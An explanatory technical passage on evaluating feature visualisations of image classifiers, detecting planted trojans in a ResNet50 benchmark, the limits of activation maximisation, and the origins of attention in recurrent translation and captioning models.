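- rate from 1 to 5 how well a generated image matched the name of a class;
- rate how well images for a hidden unit matched real image patches that strongly activated it;
- describe a generated image in their own words, without knowing the class.

VITAL did best in all three parts. A language model compared the free descriptions with the correct class names, and the median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods.

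The free descriptions are the most informative part of the study because participants had no label to guide them, but they test whether people can recognise the class, not whether they can predict what the network will do. The ratings for hidden units used real patches as the standard of comparison, and VITAL already uses patches of this kind as references. Because the real patches were the standard, the study also could not show whether VITAL's images are more useful than the patches themselves.

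In a second study, 42 people did the covered-square task for four classes and nine hidden units of ResNet50.

| Method | Correct, classes | Correct, hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.24% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | Not applicable |
| MACO | 92.86% | 88.89% |
| Fourier method | 90.48% | 87.30% |

This study did measure prediction, and VITAL performed best on hidden units. But even the Fourier method scored 87%, compared with 68% in the 2021 experiment, so the task was probably much easier. Görgün and colleagues give no scores for natural exemplars or for people without reference images. Given the 83% in Fel and colleagues' pilot, it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy came from the images. Neither MACO nor VITAL has beaten natural exemplars in a direct comparison of this kind.

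### Finding faults that researchers have planted

Predicting a unit's activation falls short of explaining a network's decision. A more practical test is whether the images help people find out why a network makes a particular mistake. Nobody knows for certain what causes an ordinary mistake, so in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted the faults themselves.

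A trojan is a fault that someone trains into a network so that a particular trigger produces a chosen wrong label. One study planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50 by training it further on ImageNet photographs, a few of which contained a trigger and carried the wrong label.

| Type of trigger | Example | Wrong label | Success rate for this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the photograph | Smiley emoji | Bullfrog | 92–98% |
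| Style applied to the whole photograph | Elephant skin | Ice cream | 82–100% |
| Object naturally present in the photograph | Fork | Cicada | 31–43% |

Only one training image in 3,000 carried a given patch or style, and about one in 1,500 had its label changed because of a given object. Half of the patch and style triggers worked only on photographs of one class. For example, the strawberry trigger made the network label a red wolf as a goose. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points, so a standard test would give little sign of a specific fault.

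Casper and colleagues first tried 16 attribution methods on photographs that contained a patch. An accurate attribution map should highlight the patch, since it causes the wrong label. Most of the maps matched its location little or no better than a simple edge detector did. Someone looking for an unknown fault would have a harder task, because they would not already have photographs that trigger it.

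They then tested methods that generate images from scratch, including feature visualisations of the target class and of the hidden units that raised its score most. For each trojan, 100 people looked at ten generated images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that people chose correctly 49% of the time with the best method. If people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about 42% of cases. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* adds that combinations of methods did better than any single one.

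The most successful existing method uses an image generator to design a patch that makes the network assign a target label, such as "cicada", to many different photographs when the patch is added to them. This is closer to the question of what would make the network label other images "cicada" than ordinary feature visualisation of the class, which shows whatever supports that label most strongly.

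A linear example shows why class visualisations can miss a trigger. Suppose the cicada logit is 3a + b, where a is the amount of insect in the image and b is the amount of fork. Among images of norm 1, the logit is highest, at 3.16, when a is about 0.95 and b is about 0.32. The fork contributes only 0.32 of that logit, so a viewer would see a cicada with perhaps a faint trace of metal. An image with b = 1 and no insect would reveal the fault, but its logit is only 1, so the search would move away from it.

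### Guessing the secret triggers

The network also contained four secret trojans, all triggered by natural objects. In the 2024 SaTML conference competition, the organisers revealed the target classes and asked teams to find the triggers by any means. Five teams submitted guesses. Each column heading in the table gives the wrong label followed by the true trigger.

| Method | Lawn mower: spoon | Drum: carrot | Coho salmon: chair | Punching bag: potted plant |
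|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

These results are impressive because guessing freely is much harder than choosing from eight options. Several of the mistakes also make sense. A barrel resembles a drum, and boxing gloves often appear near punching bags, so both guesses probably reflect what the network learned about the classes from ordinary photographs.

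Prototype Generation is the closest of the five to ordinary feature visualisation. It adjusts pixels directly, with weak regularisation and a term that rewards diversity. Its developers, Tagade and Rumbelow, found that maximising the logit tended to hide the triggers behind stronger natural features, as in the cicada example. Changing the objective to cosine similarity only reduced the problem. They doubt the method would be practical for detecting trojans on a large scale.

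RFLA-Gen2 trains an image generator to make patches that cause a network to give the wrong label, and penalises patches that resemble the target class. It also set a record in the competition's other challenge, which used the 12 known trojans and the multiple-choice test. FEUD optimises a patch too, then uses one model to describe it in words and another to redraw it more realistically.

TextCAVs uses words instead of images. It uses CLIP to turn a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's activation space, then uses the gradient to measure how much the score for "drum" rises in that direction. It does the same for a network without trojans and ranks the words by the difference. If this sensitivity is 0.9 for "drumstick" in both networks, the difference is zero. If it is 0.5 for "carrot" in the faulty network and 0.1 in the other, the difference of 0.4 suggests that the fault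 involves carrots.

Only RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs found all four triggers, and both used a network without the faults for comparison. This is a large advantage, but someone investigating a fault in a new network may have no clean version to compare it with, and another network trained on similar photographs might share the fault.

No method was reliable for style triggers. Casper and colleagues suggest that current techniques may be unable to represent them clearly, or that people may be unable to recognise them even when the image is accurate. A patch or an object can appear distinctly in a generated image, but a style is spread over the whole picture and is harder to distinguish from the method's artefacts.

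Finding a planted trigger is stronger evidence about a network's behaviour than a correct forced choice, because the researchers know that the trigger causes the wrong label. But it doesn't show that a person understands how the network reaches its decisions, since they can identify the fork without knowing which units detect it or how they affect the score for "cicada". The competitors also knew that a fault existed and which class it affected. Networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, and many real faults may not resemble them, so Casper and colleagues treat the benchmark as a basic check. They note in their 2023 paper that interpretability tools have uncovered comparatively few previously unknown faults. One of these is the baseball that changed a network's label from grey whale to great white shark.

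## When can a feature visualisation mislead about the unit it depicts?

A viewer may fail to predict a unit's behaviour because its visualisation is hard to read. Even an easily read visualisation can mislead, because a network may process a synthetic image differently from a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues investigated this possibility with experiments and mathematical proofs in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024).

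Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations show unrelated patterns while its behaviour on natural images barely changes. An outside auditor therefore can't rely on visualisations of a network that somebody else trained. They accept that such tampering may rarely be plausible, and their main results concern unaltered networks.

### Comparing visualisations with photographs, layer by layer

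If a visualisation explains how a network processes natural images, the network should process the visualisation and those images in similar ways. Photographs of the same kind of object tend to share features, such as paws in cats or wings in aeroplanes. A good visualisation of "cat" should therefore activate many of the same units across the network's layers as photographs of cats do.

Geirhos and colleagues tested this on the output units of GoogLeNet, where the right answer is known because each unit stands for one class. They picked ten classes at random, since covering all 1,000 would have taken about 1,800 years at three comparisons per second. They made ten visualisations of each class with the standard Fourier method and used only photographs that the network had classified correctly.

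For each pair of images, they computed Spearman's rank correlation across all the activations in a layer. This method replaces each activation with its rank and measures how well the two rankings agree. The result is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if the order is reversed. The table gives an invented example for a layer with four neurons, where rank 4 is the highest.

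| Image | Activations | Ranks | Correlation with the first cat photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cat photograph | 9, 6, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 |
| Second cat photograph | 5, 7, 3, 0 | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 0.8 |
| Aeroplane photograph | 3, 4, 8, 0 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.2 |
| Visualisation of "cat" | 40, 10, 90, 5 | 3, 2, 4, 1 | 0.4 |

The visualisation produces much larger activations than the photographs, but this makes no difference because only the order counts.

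A correlation of 0.4 means little without something to compare it with. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled the results:

score = (visualisation − different class) / (same class − different class)

In the example, the score is (0.4 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2), or about 0.33. A score of 1 means that visualisations resemble photographs of their class as closely as those photographs resemble one another, and a score of 0 means that visualisations resemble those photographs no more than photographs of other classes do. The real scores use averages over many pairs of images.

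The similarity score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers and rose only in the last third. A score near 0 means that the network's responses to a visualisation of "cat" and a photograph of a cat differed about as much as its responses to photographs of a cat and a pizza. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

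### How strong is this evidence?

Some similarity near the output is almost inevitable, because the search maximises the class score. The low similarity scores in the earliest layers are not very worrying. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may contain different edges and colours from a photograph. They are more concerned about the middle layers, where Olah and colleagues had found units that respond to parts of objects.

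Part of that difference could come from layout. GoogLeNet's largest layer has 802,816 activations, which is 64 channels at 112 by 112 positions, so the comparison treats each position separately. Photographs often have one main object near the centre, while visualisations tend to repeat a pattern across the whole image. Two images could therefore have a low correlation because they activate the same channels in different places. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would show how much layout matters.

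The rescaling can also exaggerate small differences. Geirhos and colleagues left out a layer only if its same-class and different-class correlations differed by less than 0.01. In a layer where they differ by 0.02, a change of 0.01 in the visualisation's correlation moves the score by 0.5.

To test whether visualisations failed simply because they differ from the training images, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the two reference values with photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes, and NINCO, a collection of objects outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, same-class photographs were still much more similar to one another than visualisations were to ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of dataset therefore does not explain the result. But the two comparisons are not quite equivalent, because both photographs in each pair came from the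 same collection. Comparing photographs of cats with paintings of cats would be closer to comparing photographs with visualisations.

A visualisation can fail the check and still depict its unit accurately. If a unit responds only to stripes, an accurate visualisation might contain nothing but stripes, while photographs of zebras would also activate units for legs and grass. A misleading visualisation can also pass. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs all show cows on grass. A realistic visualisation of a cow on grass would pass, although the cow is irrelevant to the unit. Natural exemplars can mislead in the same way, and they pass automatically because they are photographs.

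The experiment is good evidence that GoogLeNet computes a high class score for a visualisation partly differently from how it computes one for a photograph. It is weaker evidence that the visualisation misrepresents the unit. It covers only output units in one network, whereas many published visualisations show hidden channels.

### Later methods

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) introduces a method that its developers put through a version of this check. It starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise, and searches for

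arg max a(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖

In this formula, a is the unit's activation, h is the list of activations in a chosen layer, and τ is a random crop with added noise, which is the same for both images at each step. The penalty keeps the network's response to the new image close to its response to the photograph. A penalty on the pixels produced only faint patterns across the whole image, while a penalty in an early layer concentrated the changes in the parts that mattered.

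The developers measured similarity with the Pearson correlation, which uses the activations themselves instead of their ranks. Ordinary visualisations again differed from photographs. With a suitable λ, the new images resembled photographs of the class more closely, on average, than those photographs resembled one another. When λ was zero, this similarity disappeared and the new images became more like ordinary visualisations.

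The penalty partly guarantees this success, because it rewards activations like those of a real photograph. The images can still mislead. When the developers started from a photograph of an iguana and maximised "school bus", the image changed substantially, although the network had detected nothing like a school bus in the photograph. They therefore recommend using an attribution map to hide changes in areas that contributed little to the unit's original activation.

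Görgün and colleagues made a narrower comparison for VITAL, which matches the activations of real photographs. They plotted activations from ResNet50's second-to-last layer for photographs and visualisations of five dog breeds. VITAL's images fell in the middle of the right groups of photographs, while images from the Fourier method collapsed to one point far from all of them. DeepInversion's images also fell in the right groups, though it was hard to recognise a dog in them. VITAL's result is encouraging, but the method directly matches activations in several layers, and a comparison near the output does not show how the network processes the images in earlier layers.

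### What the highest point of a function reveals

Activation maximisation has a more basic limitation. It looks for the input where a function is highest, which reveals little about the function's values elsewhere.

Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit as a function f that takes an image x and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assume a perfect visualisation, which consists of the images with the lowest and highest possible activations, along with those two activations. A decoder is any rule that uses these four pieces of information to predict f(x) for every other image. A decoder can be a person who studies the two images or a computer program.

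Geirhos and colleagues then ask whether any decoder can guarantee one of three levels of prediction:

- the exact activation for any new image;
- the activation to within a chosen error, ε;
- whether the activation is closer to the unit's maximum or its minimum.

Two units can have identical visualisations but respond very differently to the same image. Let x, between 0 and 1, be the amount of the units' preferred pattern in an image. Suppose a strict unit computes x¹⁰ and a lenient unit computes 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰. Both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their visualisations are identical. But at x = 0.5, the strict unit gives about 0.001 and the lenient one about 0.999. The visualisations don't show that the strict unit responds only to nearly perfect examples of the pattern, while the lenient unit responds strongly to much weaker ones.

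A decoder receives the same information about both units, so it has to make the same prediction for both. At x = 0.5, the strict unit is close to its minimum and the lenient one is close to its maximum. A prediction of 0.5 is wrong by about 0.499 for each unit, and any other prediction is further off for one of them, so the decoder can't reach even the third level.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no decoder can guarantee a smaller error than one that always predicts the midpoint between a unit's minimum and maximum activation. That prediction is wrong by at most half the unit's range. Whatever a decoder predicts from a visualisation, some unit fits that visualisation but differs from the prediction by at least half the range on some image.

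Knowing more about the function can help, but usually not enough.

| What the viewer knows about the function | Exact activation | Within ε | Closer to maximum or minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even one trained to minimise its average error | No | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate L | No | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No | No |
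| It only rises or only falls as the inputs increase | No | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A convex function never rises above the straight line between any two points on its graph. Knowing that a unit is convex would rule out the lenient unit, but not the function f(x) = x, which has the same minimum and maximum as the strict unit. At x = 0.75, this function gives 0.75, while the strict unit gives 0.06.

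L is the maximum rate at which the activation can change as the input changes. If L is 1 and the activation has to climb from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, it must rise in a straight line, so a viewer can predict every value in between. If L is 2, the activation at x = 0.5 can be anything from 0 to 1. Networks that resist adversarial examples tend to have a smaller L. This fits the earlier finding that synthetic images were more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist them, but it does not show that a smaller L was the reason.

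The result for weighted sums is surprising, because activation maximisation recovers the weights of a linear unit when the norm of the image is fixed. The theorem instead limits each input separately to the range from 0 to 1. Take two units with inputs a and b:

f₁ = 0.9a − 0.1b + 0.1

f₂ = 0.1a − 0.9b + 0.9

The linear functions f₁ and f₂ both have a maximum of 1 at a = 1, b = 0 and a minimum of 0 at a = 0, b = 1. f₁ depends mainly on a and f₂ mainly on b, but the visualisation shows only that a raises the activation and b lowers it. When both inputs are 1, f₁ is 0.9 and f₂ is 0.1. If the search fixed the image's norm but did not limit each input separately, the best images for the two functions would point in different directions and reveal the difference. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the limits on separate inputs or adding a regulariser could make such functions easier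 to recover. So for linear units, the negative result depends on how the search limits the image.

### Does the result apply to real units?

These theorems concern the worst case. A guarantee has to hold for every function of a given type, so a single exception rules it out. A network could easily represent the exceptions in the proofs, since most consist of flat and sloping straight segments. But nobody knows how often training produces units that share a visualisation and behave very differently. Geirhos and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

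The theorems are also about a decoder's largest error on any image, so a decoder that was right about every photograph but wrong about a single pattern of noise would still fail. Geirhos and colleagues state that similar results hold for average errors, but with constants that depend on the number of inputs, which is very large for an image.

The theorems are therefore compatible with the experiments in which people predicted the responses of GoogLeNet's units well above chance. Geirhos and colleagues explain that a person's way of reading visualisations may happen to suit the units in a particular network. The same person would do badly on other functions with the same visualisations, but this doesn't matter in practice if training never produces those functions. However, a viewer can't tell from the visualisation alone whether a unit is one of the misleading ones.

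The difference between the strict and lenient units may also explain why people did well on extreme photographs and much worse on moderate ones. The two units behave alike near x = 0 and x = 1, so a viewer who mistakes one for the other can still choose correctly there. They behave differently at values in between, where the visualisation provides no information.

The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret, and Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of GoogLeNet. They started searches from photographs that strongly activated each unit and measured how much the gradient changed direction from step to step, because a perfectly linear unit would have the same gradient everywhere. Units whose gradients turned less during the first few steps tended to be easier for people to interpret (a correlation of −0.36). The relationship weakened when the researchers included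 later steps, and a second measure of linearity showed no relationship (a correlation of 0.02). They describe the evidence as preliminary.

### Methods that do not look for a maximum

MACO maximises the activation, though only among images with fixed Fourier magnitudes, so it has the same basic limitation. VITAL matches distributions of activations instead of searching for the highest one, so the theorems as stated do not cover it, even though *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* classifies it as activation maximisation.

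The ambiguity remains with VITAL, however. For a hidden unit, VITAL takes its reference patches from the photographs that activate the unit most. The strict and lenient units would have the same reference patches because both rise as x rises, so they rank every image in the same order. Without VITAL's relevance scores, they would also have the same visualisation. The scores might distinguish the units, but this is not guaranteed. Geirhos and colleagues expect their results to extend to any method that leaves many different functions possible, including the use of natural exemplars.

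EnergyDPS samples images from a reweighted distribution q(x) proportional to p(x) exp(βs(x)), where p is the original image distribution and s(x) is the unit's activation. In principle, someone who knew p, q and β exactly could calculate the activation for every image, up to a constant. But nobody knows these distributions exactly, and a few sampled images give a viewer much less information.

### Exploration and confirmation

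Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualisations for exploration but not for confirmation. Under this advice, a researcher who sees fur in a visualisation could go on to test whether the unit responds to fur, but would not present the image as proof that the unit detects it. They also advise researchers to run the similarity check on any new method and always to look at natural exemplars, though they warn that a network's developer could manipulate the exemplars too.

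Much of this advice agrees with what Olah and colleagues had already written. In *Feature Visualization*, they warned that even a genuine example can mislead by showing only one facet of what a unit responds to, and wrote that visualisation alone would never give "a completely satisfactory understanding". A few months later, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* raised the question of whether visualisations accurately show what neurons respond to. The team had examined photographs across a range of activations and generated diverse images. They had also avoided image generators, so that what each visualisation showed would be causally linked to the neuron's activation.

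They disagree more over what that causal link establishes. Olah and colleagues argued that optimisation separates the causes of a unit's behaviour from things that merely correlate with them. Their claim is reasonable for the synthetic image, because the search changes the pixels in whatever way raises the activation. But the same patterns may not cause the unit's activation in photographs, and the low similarity scores in GoogLeNet are a reason to test this separately.

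Confirming an idea about a unit requires measuring its activation on images other than the one that maximises it. A single measurement at x = 0.5 would distinguish the strict unit from the lenient one. Cammarata and colleagues took this approach with GoogLeNet's curve detectors. In *Curve Detectors*, they describe their experiments with artificial images, not the visualisations, as the most compelling evidence that the units respond to curves regardless of changes in properties such as colour.

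## How was attention introduced into recurrent networks, and what does it compute?

Researchers added attention to recurrent networks to solve a problem in machine translation. The first neural translators were pairs of recurrent networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder read the source sentence, and its last hidden state served as a summary of it. The decoder produced the translation one word at a time from this summary, its own hidden state and the words it had already produced.

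### The fixed-length bottleneck

The summary has the same size for every sentence. In *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) used an encoder with 1,000 neurons, so sentences of five and fifty words both became lists of 1,000 numbers. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of words it shares with a human translation. From English to French, their model scored 20.99 on sentences of 10 to 20 words but only 13.92 on test sentences of all lengths. Moses, a conventional system that translates phrase by phrase, scored 32.00 on the 10 to 20 word sentences and 33.30 on all lengths, so the difficulty of longer sentences does not fully explain the neural model's lower score.

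The model's long translations were often fluent but wrong. One source sentence described the difficulty of giving people access to licensed marijuana while banning cannabis businesses near schools. The French output was about balancing the rights of the child within the limits of a blood-collection company.

Cho and colleagues thought the most obvious explanation was that a fixed-length vector lacks the capacity for a long, complicated sentence. Training the model only on sentences of up to 30 words probably contributed too, as did limiting its vocabulary to 30,000 words, because long sentences are more likely to contain words outside it. Excluding sentences with such words shrinks the gap between the two scores from about 7 points to 3.6, though the remaining sentences are probably shorter too.

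Some early remedies still gave the decoder only a single summary vector. Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014), split long sentences into short clauses and translated each separately. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), fed the source sentence to the encoder backwards. Suppose the words A B C translate into X Y Z in the same order. Normally each word is three steps from its translation. If the encoder receives C B A, then A is one step from X, B is three from Y and C is five from Z. The average distance is still three, but the network can now easily learn how to begin the translation. The reversal helped considerably on long sentences.

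### A soft window over handwriting

Graves had already found a way around a similar problem in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013). His network produced the pen movements for a given text in realistic handwriting. The pen trace is about 25 times as long as the text, so the network needs to keep track of which letter it is drawing. At every step t, it computes a weight for the letter at each position u:

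φ(t, u) = Σₖ αₖ exp(−βₖ(κₖ − u)²)

Each term in the sum is a bump centred on κₖ, with height αₖ and width set by βₖ. The network computes these numbers from its hidden state. It then multiplies each letter's one-hot vector by its weight, adds the results and uses the total as an extra input.

For example, one bump with a height and β of 1, centred on the second letter of "the", gives the three letters weights of 0.37, 1 and 0.37. These add up to 1.74, so they are not shares of a whole. The formula uses only the letters' positions, not which letters they are. The centres of the bumps can only move forwards, which suits handwriting, but translation often changes the order of the words.

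### A new context vector for every output word

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) replaced the single summary of the source sentence with one encoder hidden state for every source word. The decoder computes a new weighted average of these states before each output word. ICLR (2025) later named the paper runner-up for its Test of Time award, citing its influence on transformers and large language models.

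To produce output word number i, the model takes these steps:

1. A bidirectional encoder processes the source sentence once. Each direction has 1,000 neurons, so the joined hidden state hⱼ for source word j contains 2,000 numbers. It depends on the whole sentence, but mostly on the words near position j.
2. The model scores every source position against the decoder's previous hidden state, sᵢ₋₁: eᵢⱼ = vᵀ tanh(W sᵢ₋₁ + U hⱼ).
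3. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights: αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ).
4. The weighted average of the encoder's hidden states is the context vector: cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ.
5. The decoder updates its hidden state using the context vector and the previous output word.
6. A final layer and a softmax give the probability of each word in the vocabulary.

The score in step 2 comes from a small neural network. The tables of weights W and U convert the two hidden states into lists of equal length. The network adds the lists, applies tanh to each entry, and combines the entries into one number using the weights in v. Training adjusts v, W and U together with the rest of the model, solely to make the correct translation more probable. It uses no labels showing which source word belongs to which output word.

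The decoder is a GRU, and its update in step 5 is

s̃ᵢ = tanh(A yᵢ₋₁ + B(rᵢ × sᵢ₋₁) + C cᵢ)

sᵢ = (1 − zᵢ) × sᵢ₋₁ + zᵢ × s̃ᵢ

Here yᵢ₋₁ is the embedding of the previous output word, and A, B and C are weight matrices. The network computes the gates rᵢ and zᵢ from the previous word, the previous state and the context vector. Where an entry of zᵢ is 0.1, the corresponding entry of the new state is 90% old state and 10% new material, so the context vector can have little effect on it.

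Information about the source sentence can also reach the decoder without passing through the current attention weights. The decoder's first hidden state is computed from the backward encoder's state at the first word, by which point that encoder has processed the whole sentence. Later decoder states also carry information from earlier context vectors.

### A worked example

Suppose the source sentence has three words, and their scores for the next output word are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, just as it turns a classifier's logits into class probabilities.

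If each hidden state is a single number, and the three states are 1, 0 and −1, the context vector is

0.665 × 1 + 0.245 × 0 + 0.090 × (−1) = 0.575

After the decoder produces this word, its hidden state changes, and so do the scores. If the scores become 0, 1 and 2, the context vector for the next word is −0.575. The encoder's hidden states stay the same, so the context vector changes only because the weights do.

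Like a class probability, each weight depends on all the scores. If the third score in the original example rises from 0 to 2, the weights become 0.422, 0.155 and 0.422. The first word's weight falls by more than a third, although its own score is still 2. The softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every source word contributes unless its hidden state is zero.

This flexibility requires more computation. Translating a 30-word sentence into 30 words takes 900 scores, one for each pair of source and target words. Bahdanau and colleagues considered this acceptable for translation, where most sentences have 15 to 40 words, but warned that it might limit the method in other tasks.

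### Translation with and without attention

Bahdanau and colleagues trained models with and without attention on the same 348 million words of English and French text, and tested them on 3,003 new sentences. They trained each model once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50.

| Model | Longest training sentence | BLEU, all sentences | BLEU, no unknown words |
|---|---|---|---|
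| Without attention | 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| With attention | 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| Without attention | 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| With attention | 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| With attention, trained for longer | 50 words | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses | Not applicable | 33.30 | 35.63 |

A model with attention, trained on sentences of up to 30 words, beat a model without it, trained on sentences of up to 50 words. The best attention model also slightly outperformed Moses on sentences without unknown words, even though Moses learned from an additional 418 million words of text.

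Attention helped most on long sentences. Without it, translation quality dropped sharply as sentences grew longer. The attention model trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline, even on sentences of 50 words or more. In a sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, the model without attention translated "based on his status as a health care worker" as "based on his state of health", while the model with attention translated it correctly.

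Both of the main 50-word models trained for about 110 hours, but the attention model made fewer than half as many updates, which makes its 9-point gain more convincing. However, the attention model also had a bidirectional encoder, while the other model read the sentence in one direction only, so some of the gain may have come from the second direction.

Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) made a cleaner comparison in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* by adding attention to an English–German translator with four LSTM layers and leaving the rest of the model alone. BLEU rose from 14.0 to 16.8. The gain is smaller, but the languages and the starting model also differed. Their attention models, too, translated long sentences without losing quality.

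Later work suggests that the fixed-length vector was only one cause of the trouble with long sentences. In *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation* (2016), a much deeper model without attention beat a shallower one at nearly all lengths. On long sentences, though, it did worse than the deep model with attention, which held up even beyond 70 words.

### Simpler scores and smaller windows

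Luong and colleagues also tested simpler ways to compute the scores. In the table, d is the decoder's hidden state, h is the encoder's hidden state at one position, and W is a matrix of weights. All three models attend to the whole source sentence.

| Score | Formula | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One entry of W d for each position | 18.1 |
| Dot product | d · h | 18.6 |
| General | d · (W h) | 17.3 |

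A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when the lists point in similar directions. If d is (1, 1) and the three source states are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), the scores are 2, 1 and 0. These give the same weights as before, 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and a context vector of about (1.42, 0.15). The dot product needs no extra learned parameters, but the two hidden states must be the same size. The general version can learn which entries of one state to compare with which entries of the other.

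The location score computes the weights from the decoder's state alone, without using the source states. The improvement from 14.0 to 16.8 came from this version, so attention can improve a translator considerably even when the weights do not depend directly on the words in the source sentence.

Luong and colleagues got poor results with additive scoring, the kind Bahdanau and colleagues had used, but suspected that a simplification in their own version was to blame. Their results are therefore weak evidence against additive scoring. The differences in the table are also small, and the team lacked the resources to test every combination.

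Their models compute the attention weights at a different point in the process. Bahdanau and colleagues use the decoder's state from before the current step. Luong and colleagues first update the decoder with the previous output word, then compute the weights, and finally combine the context vector with the decoder's state to predict the next word:

d̃ = tanh(W[c; d])

The square brackets mean that the two lists are joined. This order affects how to read the weights. When Luong and colleagues extracted word alignments from models with dot-product or general scoring, they matched each set of weights with the word that had just entered the decoder rather than the word it was about to predict.

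They also passed d̃ to the decoder as an extra input at the next step, to give it information about earlier alignments. This "input feeding" raised BLEU from 16.8 to 18.1.

Global attention covers every source word. Local attention covers only a window of up to 10 words on either side of a chosen position, p. The simplest version sets p to the number of the current output word, on the assumption that both languages have roughly the same word order. The other version predicts p from the decoder's state:

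p = S × sigmoid(vᵀ tanh(W d))

S is the length of the source sentence, and the sigmoid function gives a number between 0 and 1. In a 30-word sentence, a sigmoid output of 0.4 puts the centre at word 12 and the window from word 2 to word 22. The model computes a softmax inside the window and then multiplies each weight by a factor that falls with distance from the centre. The factor is 1 at word 12, 0.61 at word 17 and 0.14 at word 22. The weights then add up to less than 1, so they are no longer strictly shares.

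Local attention with a predicted centre and the general score reached 19.0 BLEU, the best result for a single model before a separate step replaced unknown words. This was 5 points higher than the model without attention, but part of the gain came from input feeding.

### Attention over an image

*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) combined a convolutional network with a recurrent one to caption photographs. Earlier systems usually took one vector from the top of the convolutional network, but this one used the channels of a lower layer in VGG, a network already trained to classify photographs.

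This layer has 512 channels, each with 14 by 14 positions. The values of all the channels at one position form a vector of 512 numbers, so the photograph becomes 196 vectors. These take the place of the encoder's hidden states in a translator. Before each word of the caption, a small neural network scores all 196 vectors against the previous hidden state of an LSTM, and a softmax converts the scores into weights. The LSTM then receives the context vector and the previous word.

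Neighbouring positions in this grid are 16 pixels apart in the network's 224-pixel-wide input, but each position's vector depends on a much larger area that overlaps heavily with its neighbours' areas. Xu and colleagues enlarge the grid of weights by a factor of 16 and blur it to draw a map over the photograph. A bright spot on the map marks the centre of the area that a vector depends on but does not show where that area ends.

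Two additions to the model also affect how to interpret the weights. One is a gate, β, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the whole context vector. A gate of 0.1 would reduce the earlier context of 0.575 to an LSTM input of 0.0575. The attention weights still add up to 1, so a map of them looks the same whether the gate is nearly closed or fully open.

The other addition is a penalty during training:

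λ Σᵢ (1 − Σₜ αₜᵢ)²

The inner sum is the total weight that position i receives over the whole caption. The penalty encourages the model to cover all parts of the photograph. A 10-word caption distributes a total weight of 10 over 196 positions, so the positions' totals cannot all reach 1. The penalty is then smallest when every position receives the same total, about 0.05. Xu and colleagues found that the penalty improved the captions, but it also makes the weights partly reflect a preference that the researchers built in, not only what was useful for predicting each word.

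### Soft and hard attention

The weighted average that Bahdanau and colleagues used is called soft attention. Xu and colleagues compared it with hard attention, which picks a single position at random, using the weights as probabilities. In the worked example, soft attention gives a context of 0.575. Hard attention gives a context of 1 with probability 66.5%, 0 with probability 24.5% and −1 with probability 9%, so its average over many draws is also 0.575.

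In hard attention, the sampled position is a more literal record of what entered the context vector, because the other positions contribute nothing to it. Those other positions can still influence the generated word through the LSTM's hidden state, which is initialised from an average of all 196 vectors.

Soft attention is easier to train because a small change in a score produces a small change in the context vector, so the gradient can pass through it. The gradient can't pass through a random draw of a position, so Xu and colleagues used REINFORCE, which learns by trial and error. The model draws a position for each word and computes the log-probability of the correct caption. Training makes the drawn positions more likely if this value is higher than a running average of past values, and less likely if it is lower.

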